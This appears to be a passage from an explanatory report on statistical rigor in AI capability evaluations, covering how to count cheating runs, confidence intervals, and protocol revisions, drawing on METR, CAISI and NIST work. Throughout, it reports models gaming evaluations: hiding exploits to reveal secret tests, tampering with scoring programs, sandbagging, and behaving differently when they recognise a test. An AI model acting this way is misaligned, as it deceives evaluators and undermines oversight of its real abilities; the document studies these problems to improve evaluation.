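Averaging the ratings reduces the effect of one reviewer's occasional mistake, but it can also hide a real problem that only one reviewer notices. If one reviewer gives a rating of 10 and the others give 2 and 1, the average is 4.3 and the run falls below the cut-off. A careful protocol would also send people the runs on which the reviewers disagree strongly. CAISI used such disagreements to find and rewrite unclear rules in its list. It also began with reviewers that flagged too much, since people can dismiss a false alarm but will never see a case that no reviewer flags. CAISI has since contributed these practices to a joint paper with the UK's AI Security Institute and other evaluators, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

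METR (2025) found that access to a model's private reasoning made little difference in spotting this kind of cheating, probably because an exploit has to appear in the model's code or other output. The reasoning helped much more in spotting sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. METR cautions that its collection contained few natural examples and that many of the prompted ones were obvious.

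Some runs will remain unclear. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) had agents try to improve a machine-learning program, and compared the score each agent reported with one from a trusted copy of the scoring program. In a control condition where the agent changed nothing, the two scores still disagreed in 7 of 120 runs with one model and 4 of 120 with another. Atinafu and Cohen labelled these runs "inconclusive" because a mismatch without evidence of tampering could come from noise or a subtle difference in the data. A team that counted every mismatch as cheating would have misclassified these 11 runs.

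Preventing cheating is better than arguing about how to count it. When Atinafu and Cohen left the scoring program open to editing, agents that had not been told to cheat tampered with it in half of their runs. Scoring with a protected copy kept the tampering from affecting the results, but runs took roughly 25% to 31% longer. The experiment used only small models, so leading models may tamper at a different rate.

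### Discard the run or fail it?

Evaluators who find that a run succeeded by cheating can discard it, count it as a failure or let the success stand. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests finding and discarding these runs if cheating is rare. If cheating is common and affects many tasks, CAISI suggests adding a language model to the scoring system to check for broken rules and automatically fail the runs that break them.

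When cheating is rare, it makes little difference whether testers fail the affected runs or discard them. If a model passes 500 of 1,000 runs but cheats in three of those passes, its score is 49.7% if the three count as failures and 49.8% if they are discarded. When cheating is common, discarding runs can distort the result, because models probably cheat more often on tasks they can't solve honestly, and removing those runs would leave an easier test. Failing them may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. CAISI's approach also leaves testers with a choice to make after they see the results, unless the protocol says how much cheating is "common".

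METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model cheated. Its main measure is now a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, an automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and people confirmed that 14 of these involved cheating. Counting those 14 runs as failures lowered the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. METR would have concluded that the model posed a low risk either way.

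The choice mattered much more in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In some runs, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating runs as failures, about 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

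The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The gap can be this large because METR fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds where it crosses 50%. Sol would probably solve most of the short tasks, so a few long ones largely determine the crossing point. If the model cheats on those, changing how those runs count can move the crossing point a long way.

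METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and the two higher figures exceed that limit. Discarding the cheating runs also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the 95% interval for the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. Even the 11.3-hour estimate has an interval of 5 to 40 hours. That estimate also depends on METR having caught the cheating, and on the wording of prompts and task instructions, which may affect how often a model cheats.

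METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. Its own test was inconclusive, so it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it relies more on the developer's evidence than it would have if the outside test had succeeded.

A rule that counts cheating runs as failures can only apply to the ones reviewers find. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open, because this suggests OpenAI could also detect something worse. If a later model appears to cheat much less, it may have improved, or it may have learned to avoid detection.

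### What if the task or its scoring is wrong?

Some faults affect every run of a task. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, each graded automatically by running tests on the model's code. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, so many of the failures recorded for models were caused by the tests.

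The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because models often failed them. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. The other 362 problems may include more, such as ones whose tests accept wrong solutions. An audit of frequent failures is unlikely to find those, because models appear to solve them.

Checking only failures can make a score less accurate. Suppose a test has 20 tasks, of which two are impossible and two accept any answer. A model solves half of the other 16, so it passes those eight and the two that accept anything. Its score is 50%, which happens to match its true ability. If testers examine only the failures, they will remove the two impossible tasks and report ten out of 18, or 55.6%.

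When METR reviewed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's failed runs, it found seven tasks that were ambiguous or required tools the model didn't have. Removing them raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called the procedure highly biased because it had investigated only failures. The earlier GPT-5's time horizon also rose by about 28%, so the faulty tasks hardly affected the comparison between the two models. They would matter much more if a company were comparing one model with a fixed safety threshold.

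If a task is faulty, testers should remove or repair it for every model and every run, including successful ones. They should also review a random sample of successful runs as carefully as the failures. They can do both without knowing which result the developer would prefer.

### How does the invented company count its runs?

The invented company has finished its 100 runs. The model broke into the server and retrieved the hidden file in 52 of them, and failed in 30. Another eight ended when the company's equipment crashed. In the remaining ten, the model submitted the right answer without breaking in, because it found a copy of the file in a folder that a harness error had left open.

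| Counting rule | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude crashes and count cheating as failure | 52 of 92 | 56.5% |
| Exclude crashes and discard cheating | 52 of 82 | 63.4% |
| Exclude crashes and count cheating as success | 62 of 92 | 67.4% |
| Count crashes and cheating as failures | 52 of 100 | 52.0% |

These figures combine all the runs. The company's protocol instead averages the success rates of the 20 tasks, which could give slightly different results if the crashes affected some tasks more than others. The safety framework requires stronger safeguards at 60%. Using the same 100 transcripts, two of the rules put the model below that threshold and two put it above.

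The 52% figure is useful to a customer who wants to know how often the whole system works, if the customer would use the same unreliable equipment. It is of little use to a risk assessor, because an attacker would not have to use the company's broken servers. If the logs showed that the model had caused three of the crashes by flooding its target with traffic, those three runs would count as failures, and the rate in the first row would fall to 52 of 95, or 54.7%.

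The right figure for how often the model demonstrably broke in is 56.5%. Using it to measure ability means assuming that the model would have failed all ten of the runs in which it cheated, had the folder been closed. That is cautious when the ability is useful, but tends to understate the risk when the ability is dangerous. Assuming success in all ten gives 67.4%, a sensible upper limit for a risk assessor. The rate is 63.4% if the model would have done as well in those ten runs as in the other 82, but that assumption is hard to defend if it cheated because it was stuck.

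A researcher studying the model's honesty would instead count every attempt to cheat, including any that failed. The model cheated successfully in ten of the 92 runs that didn't crash, or 10.9%.

The company's protocol excludes runs in which equipment crashed and counts cheating as failure, so its official result is 56.5%. The company cannot yet call the model "below the line", because the protocol also requires the whole 95% interval to be under 60%. The team would like to close the folder and repeat the ten affected runs to see whether the model could have broken in without cheating, and to replace the eight runs that crashed. But its protocol, unlike the one for EnvOS, did not provide for replacements, so either step would mean changing the rules after seeing the score.

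Whatever it decides, the company should publish all four counts alongside the percentage. Publishing them reveals nothing about the secret tasks, and a reader who disagrees with the company's rule can work out the result under another one.

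## What must the data satisfy before they can support a strong claim?

The invented company's official result is 56.5%, from 52 successes in 92 valid runs. The company wants to announce that its model is below the 60% line, but that kind of claim needs more evidence than most. The weakest claim a tester can make is that a model did something once. A stronger claim is that the model does it at a stated rate, and the strongest is that the model cannot do it at all.

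A single valid success supports only the weakest claim, that the model can do the task. If the model broke into one dummy server without cheating, it can break into a server like that, even if it fails every later attempt. For some dangerous abilities, one success is reason enough to act. But one run doesn't show whether the model would succeed 90% of the time or 2% of the time.

Even the weakest claim needs a result that luck could not easily produce. Retrieving a hidden file meets this standard, but a small gain on a noisy measurement does not. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to have made progress, but METR checked and found only random noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real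 improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

A claim about a rate is a prediction about future attempts, so it needs many runs under conditions like those of future use. Researchers at Princeton University tested agents built on 14 models and found that rewording a request without changing its meaning could make an agent fail. A rate measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for another. The researchers also object to calling a model reliable because it usually succeeds. A model that succeeds on 70% of independent attempts will succeed five times in a row only about 17% of the time.

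No test can prove that a model cannot do something, because that claim covers every attempt by anyone, with any prompt or tool. Testers can at best show that the success rate is below some level under stated conditions. When the ability is dangerous, however, developers usually want to claim that the model does not have it.

### When may a company say "below the line"?

When a safety argument requires 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold, METR's 2024 protocol has testers run each task once and calculate a 95% interval. If the interval includes the threshold, they must either keep rerunning all the tasks until the whole interval is below it or treat the model as above it.

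For the invented test, the simplest calculation treats all 92 runs as independent. The standard error is √(0.565 × 0.435 / 92), or about 5.2 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 46% to 67%. Because the interval includes 60%, the claim fails and the company must add the stronger safeguards, though it hasn't shown that the model is above 60% either. If the score stayed at 56.5%, the company would need about 780 independent runs to bring the top of the interval below 60%.

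Repeating the test until the interval looks right biases the result, as does choosing when to stop. If a model's true rate is exactly 60%, a single check has about a 2.5% chance of putting the whole interval below 60%. If the team checks after each of five equal batches and stops at the first favourable result, the chance rises to about 7%. METR's rule therefore requires a correction for early stopping. For five checks, using a 99% interval each time instead of a 95% one is a simple correction, though slightly stricter than necessary. The invented company planned only one check, so it needs no correction.

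A real threshold raised the same difficulty in the autumn of 2026. As Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), Anthropic plans stronger security and monitoring once AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR's November report on the company estimated that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

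thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold already. The interval for the speed-up can't settle this alone, because it includes values above and below two. METR also attributed only about 80% of the speed-up to AI, and its data ran to October, so the estimate doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong in August. But the data could not support a confident claim that Anthropic was still below the threshold in October. If Anthropic applied METR's 2024 rule to this threshold, it would have to act as though it had crossed the threshold.

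### Why are five attempts at one task not five independent results?

The interval of 46% to 67% is too narrow because it is calculated as if each run were an independent test. The invented company gave its model up to five attempts at each of only 20 tasks, and a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again for the same reason.

METR found this pattern when it tested GPT-5 on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the invented company's tasks followed the same pattern, and the model succeeded about half the time on the mixed ones, the company's 92 runs would give about as much information as 27 independent runs. The interval would extend from about 38% to 75%.

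Under the same assumptions, even unlimited attempts at the same tasks would leave an uncertainty of about 18 points either side of the score, because the company would still have tested only 20 servers. The company would need new tasks to narrow the interval further.

What the data must satisfy depends on what the score is supposed to describe. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), distinguish benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider class of similar questions that the test represents.

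| What the invented company wants to describe | How it treats the runs | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Servers like these | All 92 runs are independent | 46% to 67% |
| Servers like these | Attempts at one task resemble each other, as with GPT-5 | 38% to 75% |
| Only these 20 servers | The same pattern, but the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty | 51% to 62% |

The last interval is the narrowest because the company has tested every server it is making a claim about. Two more complete rounds of 100 runs at the same success rate would bring this interval just below 60%, before any correction for repeated checks. Running all the tasks again, as METR instructs, can therefore establish a claim about those tasks, but not about ordinary business servers if the 20 tasks vary this much. The company's safety framework covers business servers, so the company was right to treat tasks, not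 runs, as the independent units in its protocol.

Keller and colleagues compared ways of calculating confidence intervals using results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks. The usual method averages the scores across questions and calculates the standard error from their spread. NIST's *New Report* explains that this gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the benchmark's own questions. The intervals are valid for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider class of similar questions, but more attempts per question can make them narrower. Two models may differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider class.

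NIST also tried generalized linear mixed models, a standard statistical method in other fields, to estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. These gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but rely on more assumptions, only some of which testers can check. They also separate variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. One group of AI models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on logic problems. Their answers to the same question were more consistent on the table problems than on the logic problems, but their performance varied more between questions. If a tester can afford extra runs, new questions are therefore the better choice for the table problems, while repeated attempts are more useful for the logic problems.

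These methods treat the questions in a test as a sample from a larger population, although people generally write or choose them by hand. The invented company cannot use a formula to determine whether its dummy servers resemble real ones. Experts may also misjudge which questions are difficult for a model. On the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models.

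### What do zero successes prove?

If a model's true success rate is p and its runs are independent, the chance that it fails all n runs is (1 − p)^n. When a model does fail every run, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For more than about 20 runs, 3/n is a good approximation.

| Runs, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 more attempts at that rate |
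|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | Over 99% |
| 60 | 5% | 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

Twenty failures in a row are compatible with a model that succeeds about one time in seven. Even after 300 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be about 1%, which would give an attacker with 100 attempts a better than even chance of getting in. Whether a 1% success rate is acceptable depends on how many attempts an attacker can make and how much damage one success would do.

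The bounds assume that the team fixed the number of runs in advance and that the runs are independent. A test of 300 runs might consist of five attempts at each of 60 tasks. If the model gets the same result on every attempt at a task, the test contains only 60 independent results, and the upper bound for similar tasks rises from 1% to 5%.

### What can more runs not fix?

Extra runs reduce random error, but they don't correct faults in the test itself. If a harness cuts off the model's instructions, 3,000 failed runs will give a precise estimate of how the model performs with incomplete instructions.

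To catch such problems, METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines suggest running a well-known reference model through the whole procedure and checking that its score is reasonable. The guidelines also list low success rates on easy tasks and wildly different scores on the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten, as possible signs of poor elicitation. The varied scores could also come from a crash, ambiguous instructions or a lucky guess. A model that passes these checks may still have abilities that nobody has elicited.

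The model may also be sandbagging (doing badly on purpose), or its developer may have altered it to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of its ability. METR argues that active elicitation makes this kind of alteration harder. It also suggests testing the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to act weaker than it is until it sees a secret password. The testers run the evaluation without the password. If the locked model scores as well as the unlocked one, the procedure has recovered the hidden ability.

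METR did not require this check. It is probably most useful when testers fail it, because they then know that their methods can miss a hidden ability. Passing is weaker evidence, since methods that unlock an ability hidden for practice might not work on a model that learned to hide its abilities in another way.

A third problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently, as happened in the earlier work by Apollo Research and OpenAI. This matters most when testers want to know what a model tends to do, such as whether it disobeys instructions when nobody seems to be watching.

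Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves 5% of the time when it thinks the situation is real. In 300 test runs, it has about a 22% chance of never misbehaving. If that happened, the testers would report an upper bound of 1%, when the true rate in ordinary use is 5%. If the model recognised every test, they would never see it misbehave. More runs of the same test wouldn't help, so the testers would need more realistic situations or evidence from actual use. Until they have either, they should limit their claim to how the model behaves under test.

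### What happens when the tasks are too few or too easy?

A test can establish the limit of a model's ability only if it includes tasks that the model fails. METR had too few tasks of this kind when it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. It estimated the model's time horizon as at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

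Five tasks are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If a model passed three of them, the 95% interval for its success rate on such tasks would run from about 15% to 95%. METR declined to give a more precise estimate. Readers could also mistake "at least" for a guaranteed minimum, but METR's interval starts at 8.5 hours. However, METR thought its tasks could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones.

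There were signs of this problem with an earlier model. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to set an upper limit, so it was unclear whether AI progress had sped up or the estimate was a statistical accident. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement was "extremely noisy."

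Adding harder tasks can be a short-lived remedy. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number lasting at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. This made its estimates for recent models more precise, but Mythos Preview reached the limit of the new collection within about two months.

When suitable tasks are scarce, results also depend more on the method of analysis. METR (2026) reported in March that there were many other reasonable ways to fit the curve behind its time horizons. Most lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models, and they often raised the 80% ones. A 95% interval usually covers only the uncertainty within the chosen method, so readers also need to know how much the result changes under a different one.

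Demanding higher reliability makes the shortage of tasks worse. METR does not publish time horizons for a 99% success rate because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. A few broken tasks could also change the result substantially. People who want to let an AI system work unsupervised may need this kind of measurement.

Adding tasks of the same kind doesn't make a test more like real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences between the benchmark's tasks and real work that METR has acknowledged. A program scores every task, none involves working with or against other agents, and mistakes have severe consequences in only a few. Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers or pose existential risks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and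 Google to argue that real work is much messier than the benchmark and that models can manage only much shorter tasks in real work.

METR's findings partly support these critics. Agents did worse on its messier tasks, and their performance fell substantially when scoring covered the overall quality of their work instead of just automatic checks. Witkin's conclusion still seems too strong, because success on a long, well-defined programming task is evidence about tasks of that kind. It is also worrying evidence about hacking, where an attacker often has a clear goal and can easily check whether an attempt worked. Company data are biased in a different way, since employees choose which work to give to an AI.

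Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warn in the rest of the title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, AI models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the results useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Open-ended tasks like these can reveal weaknesses that automatic scoring misses, but their results depend partly on the scorers' judgement.

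### Do formal grades of evidence help?

Some researchers want to grade each result so that a manager can quickly see how far to trust it. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, propose three tiers. The top tier is for preregistered results that have passed an audit. The middle tier is for unaudited results from several seeds (random starting points for training or sampling), and the lowest is for results from a single seed.

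Under Lu and colleagues' scheme, a top-tier result can support a decision to adopt a system if few of its outputs break the required format. A lower-tier result can inform the decision but can't justify it alone, and it should lead to a further audit or human review. Lu and colleagues developed the scheme in studies of translation and of programs that find relationships between people, places and things in documents. They did not test dangerous abilities.

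Their main experiment shows why an audit needs to do more than repeat the runs. It compared two programs by the gap between their performance on relationships stated within one sentence and on those spread across several. The first program's gap was 0.031 larger than the second's under the original answer key but 0.005 smaller, effectively a tie, under a corrected key, even though neither program's answers had changed. Across 57 such checks, a change in the scoring conditions reversed the order of two programs 13 times, although ten of these reversals involved the same choice of scoring threshold.

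The scheme can be strict. Lu and colleagues audited 17 language-model set-ups and, after allowing for statistical uncertainty, found that none met the formatting standard. But they fixed their analysis plan on 3 October 2026, when some of the data for their main tests already existed. They disclose this and describe those tests as "confirmatory in discipline rather than prospectively registered", but a manager who saw only the word "preregistered" would probably assume that the plan came before the data.

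METR's 2024 guidelines ask evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they believe any safety margin they used is large enough. Ideally, another team then tries to beat their score, and someone later compares the model's actual performance with the evaluators' forecast.

A tier describes what the researchers did, whereas METR's declaration makes a claim about the model that others can prove wrong. However, the declaration covers only what the evaluators know, so a team that put little effort into elicitation could honestly declare that it knew of no easy improvements. METR also doesn't expect evaluators to rule out that another team could try 100 strategies and find one that works. The declaration is therefore much more valuable if a second team looks for improvements and the evaluators know beforehand that it will.

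Grades are most useful as a limit on what people may claim. A result from a single run should never support a claim about a rate. Relying on a high grade is riskier, because careful procedure can't make up for weak elicitation or a model that recognises the test. Each claim drawn from an evaluation also needs its own grade, because a single grade for the whole evaluation hides the differences between claims. The invented company's 92 runs are excellent evidence that its model can break into a server like those in the test, fair evidence that it does so roughly half the time, and inadequate evidence that its success rate is below 60%.

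## How are the rules changed from one version to the next?

The invented company would have to change its protocol after seeing the score if it wanted to repeat the ten runs in which its model cheated. Readers will want to know whether the change fixed the test or just gave the company a more convenient result.

Most evaluation programmes eventually need revising, because testers find broken tasks and analysts find mistakes. METR said it hoped to improve its 2024 evaluation resources "with explicit versioning". Readers can see from a version number that something has changed, but they also need to know how the change affects older scores.

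### Three kinds of change

A clarification makes a rule easier to follow without changing any results. An amendment changes results, but the old and new results still measure the same thing, so the team can update old scores. A new protocol measures something different, so its scores belong in a separate series.

Teams have an incentive to call every change a clarification, but they can easily check whether it is one by applying the old and new wording to all their existing runs. If even one run moves from success to failure, or from valid to invalid, the change is an amendment. This check doesn't work for instructions that the model reads, because an old transcript can't show what the model would have done with different instructions. It is therefore safer to treat any change to the prompt as an amendment and repeat the runs.

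| Kind of change | What the team records | What happens to old runs |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Date, reason, approver, whether anyone had seen results, and confirmation that no run changed | They stand |
| Amendment | The same first four items, plus the score under both rules | The team rescores them if the transcripts contain enough information, and otherwise repeats them |
| New protocol | The same first four items, plus a list of the older models it has retested | They stay under the old version's name, and the team tests again any model it wants to compare |

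The test's owner, or someone else who does not decide on release, should approve changes to the rules. Readers have reason to look more closely at a change made after seeing results, especially if it moved the score in the direction the company wanted. Such a change may still be in good faith, since some faults only become visible in the results.

### METR's time horizon, from 1.0 to 1.1

When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it estimated the model's time horizon (the length of task the model completes half the time) at 289 minutes. In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of the measure, and the estimate for the same model rose to 320 minutes.

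METR changed its tasks and its testing software at the same time. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored, or because it had revised its estimate of how long a person would need. It also replaced Vivaria, its own testing software, with Inspect, an open-source alternative from the AI Security Institute. To separate the two effects, METR also ran the old tasks on the new software.

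| Tasks | Software | Opus 4.5's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Vivaria | 289 minutes |
| Old | Inspect | 270 minutes |
| New | Inspect | 320 minutes |

On these figures, the new software lowered the estimate by 19 minutes and the new tasks raised it by 50 minutes. Both effects are small compared with the uncertainty, and some of the difference is chance variation between runs. The interval around the first estimate ran from under two hours to about 21 hours, and the new tasks narrowed it to roughly three to 12 hours. The software affected some models more than others. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on the old tasks with Vivaria than with Inspect.

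Other models' time horizons changed much more. GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Progress looked faster because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose. For models released since 2023, the estimated time for the horizon to double fell from 165 days to 131.

METR had no rigid criteria for choosing the new tasks, so it thinks they probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Version 1.1 therefore estimates a slightly different quantity, a change METR thought worthwhile to get better tasks. If so, 1.1 is a new protocol, although it is numbered as a minor update.

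METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had tested before. Of the rest, some were no longer available, some would have needed large changes to the harness, and others were too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. To draw a trend back to 2019, METR combined the new estimates with its old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and gave those three points a mixed colour on its chart to show where they came from.

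METR keeps both versions on its website under separate labels, with the data and the analysis code. Even so, an old figure can easily appear without its label. In August 2026, an FAQ answer on the same page still gave GPT-5's time horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, which matches the version 1.0 estimate.

### The March correction

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. For each model, METR estimates the chance p of success on a task that takes a person time t. Its formula is equivalent to

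p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model should succeed on about 82% of one-hour tasks. If β is 1, it should succeed on about 92%.

A program finds the values of h and β that best fit the runs. METR's program also penalized large values of β, a technique called regularization, which made every curve too shallow. A strong model succeeds on most of METR's tasks, so a curve that falls too slowly from those successes reaches 50% at too long a task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. It changed those of earlier models less, and it generally raised the 80% horizons.

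The correction was an amendment. The runs were sound, so METR only had to repeat the calculation for each model. METR noted in the page's update log, in a single line dated 3 March, that it had fixed a regularization mistake affecting its measurements. The line omits the size and direction of the effect, which METR explained in a post 17 days later. METR also kept the label 1.1 for the measure, so a reader who compares a January figure with an April one may unknowingly mix two calculations. A new label, such as 1.1.1, would have prevented this.

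The same post shows how far other defensible choices could have moved the results. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes if METR uses only the private ones. Most of that gap comes from a few public tasks on which the model did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of those tasks. Fitting a different reasonable curve lowers recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

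In one check, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizon as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the model's record was now strictly better. A few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallow, and without them it could fall more steeply.

Unlike the March correction, these alternatives do not fix a mistake in METR's method. A team that could switch to any reasonable method after seeing its results could move a score like this one by a third. METR kept its method and published the alternatives as checks. It also compared the curves by fitting each one without one family of similar tasks and measuring how well it predicted the results on that family, a test that does not depend on which answer anyone prefers. A curve with the same slope for every model did best. A team could write a criterion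 like this into its protocol for choosing between methods later.

Because METR publishes its data, outsiders can test its choices too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but taking account of people's failed attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. This is a blog post whose code was almost all written by AI, so it deserves some caution, but it suggests that revisions affect claims about the rate of growth less than claims about a single model. Still, METR's change of tasks in January shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth.

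METR soon needed another version because even the enlarged set of tasks was nearly saturated, according to its progress report for February. METR (2026) called for still longer tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues published the next update in November. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. Results from the update's open-ended tasks should have their own series, because having a researcher judge a proposal is a different kind of measurement from having a program check code.

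### Corrected questions and corrected scores

In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems and labelled the new edition "v2". Tier 4, the hardest part, went from 50 problems to 43. If the only change was the removal of seven problems, a model that had solved 20 of the original 50 (40%) would now score 46.5% if it had failed all seven and 30.2% if it had solved them all. An old percentage therefore can't be converted into a new one by a formula.

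If only the answer key was wrong, an evaluator that has kept a model's answers can mark them again. If the wording of a problem has changed, the model has to answer it again. With this many corrections, it is simpler and safer to treat the new edition as a new protocol and retest every model that matters.

ARC Prize revised results without releasing a new test. When it launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, its paper gave the best score by a leading model as 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The April revision gave 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Both scores are near zero, while people can solve all the games, but the revision changed which model was in front. It also changed any measure of progress expressed as a multiple of the launch result. Claude Opus 5's later score of 30.2% is about 82 times the first figure and about 60 times the second. Anyone who quotes the launch result should say which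 edition of the paper it comes from.

### How CAISI rewrote its hacking rules

CAISI's old instructions for the hacking benchmark CVE-Bench restricted the model to the information, files and machines it had been given. They also warned that it would fail if it searched online for published attacks or more details of the weakness it had to exploit.

CAISI later decided that these instructions were both too strict and too loose. Human researchers often download a program's source code to study and test it, and CAISI thought it reasonable for a model to do so too. But the instructions did not require the model to use the weakness named in the task, so a model that overwhelmed the server with random data, as GPT-4o did, could produce the required outcome without breaking any stated rule.

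Under the new instructions, the model may download and inspect the source code but may not look up exploit code or analyses of the weakness. A separate rule requires the model to use the named weakness. If the model causes the outcome in another way, the task ends and the attempt counts as a failure.

CAISI presents these changes as improvements in clarity, but they can alter results. The team could apply the rule about the named weakness to old transcripts, which show how each model attacked the server. This would be a little unfair, because a model given the rule might have spent its time on the intended attack. The permission to download source code is harder to apply to old runs. A model that followed the old instructions never had the code, so its failure doesn't show what it could have done with it. The team therefore needs new runs to produce scores under the new rules.

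Clearer rules also helped the language models that search CAISI's transcripts for cheating. They raised fewer false alarms once they had the new prompts, though CAISI does not say how many fewer. One likely reason is that the new prompts specify whether downloading source code counts as looking up extra details. So the number of runs flagged as suspicious can fall after a revision even if models cheat as often as before. To compare rates of cheating across versions, evaluators should use only cases that people have confirmed.

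### What if a model has already crossed the threshold?

METR's 2024 protocol allows a developer to build a better test after a model crosses an early-warning threshold, because the model may not need expensive safeguards. But METR warns that a developer who shaped the new test to get the answer it wanted would undermine its public commitment. METR therefore proposes that independent experts and, where possible, the public examine the new test and its results.

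Organisations do not always publish the comments they receive on draft rules. NIST, for example, gave people 60 days to comment on its draft guidance for benchmark tests but did not plan to publish the comments, although the law might require it to disclose them. Readers can compare the draft with a later version to see what changed, but they may not be able to find out who asked for a change or why.

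METR also designed its 2024 score so that evaluators could add tasks without changing the thresholds. Suppose a model passes all ten easy tasks and five of the ten hard ones, a success rate of 75%. If the evaluator adds 20 more easy tasks and the model passes them all, the rate rises to 87.5%, although the model is no better. METR's score adds together the average success rate at each level of difficulty, so it is 1.5 both times. This works only if the new tasks at each level are about as hard for models as the old ones, and METR had not tested the method experimentally. Its later time-horizon measure accounts for the length of each task, but GPT-5's estimate still rose by 55% when the tasks changed.

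### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

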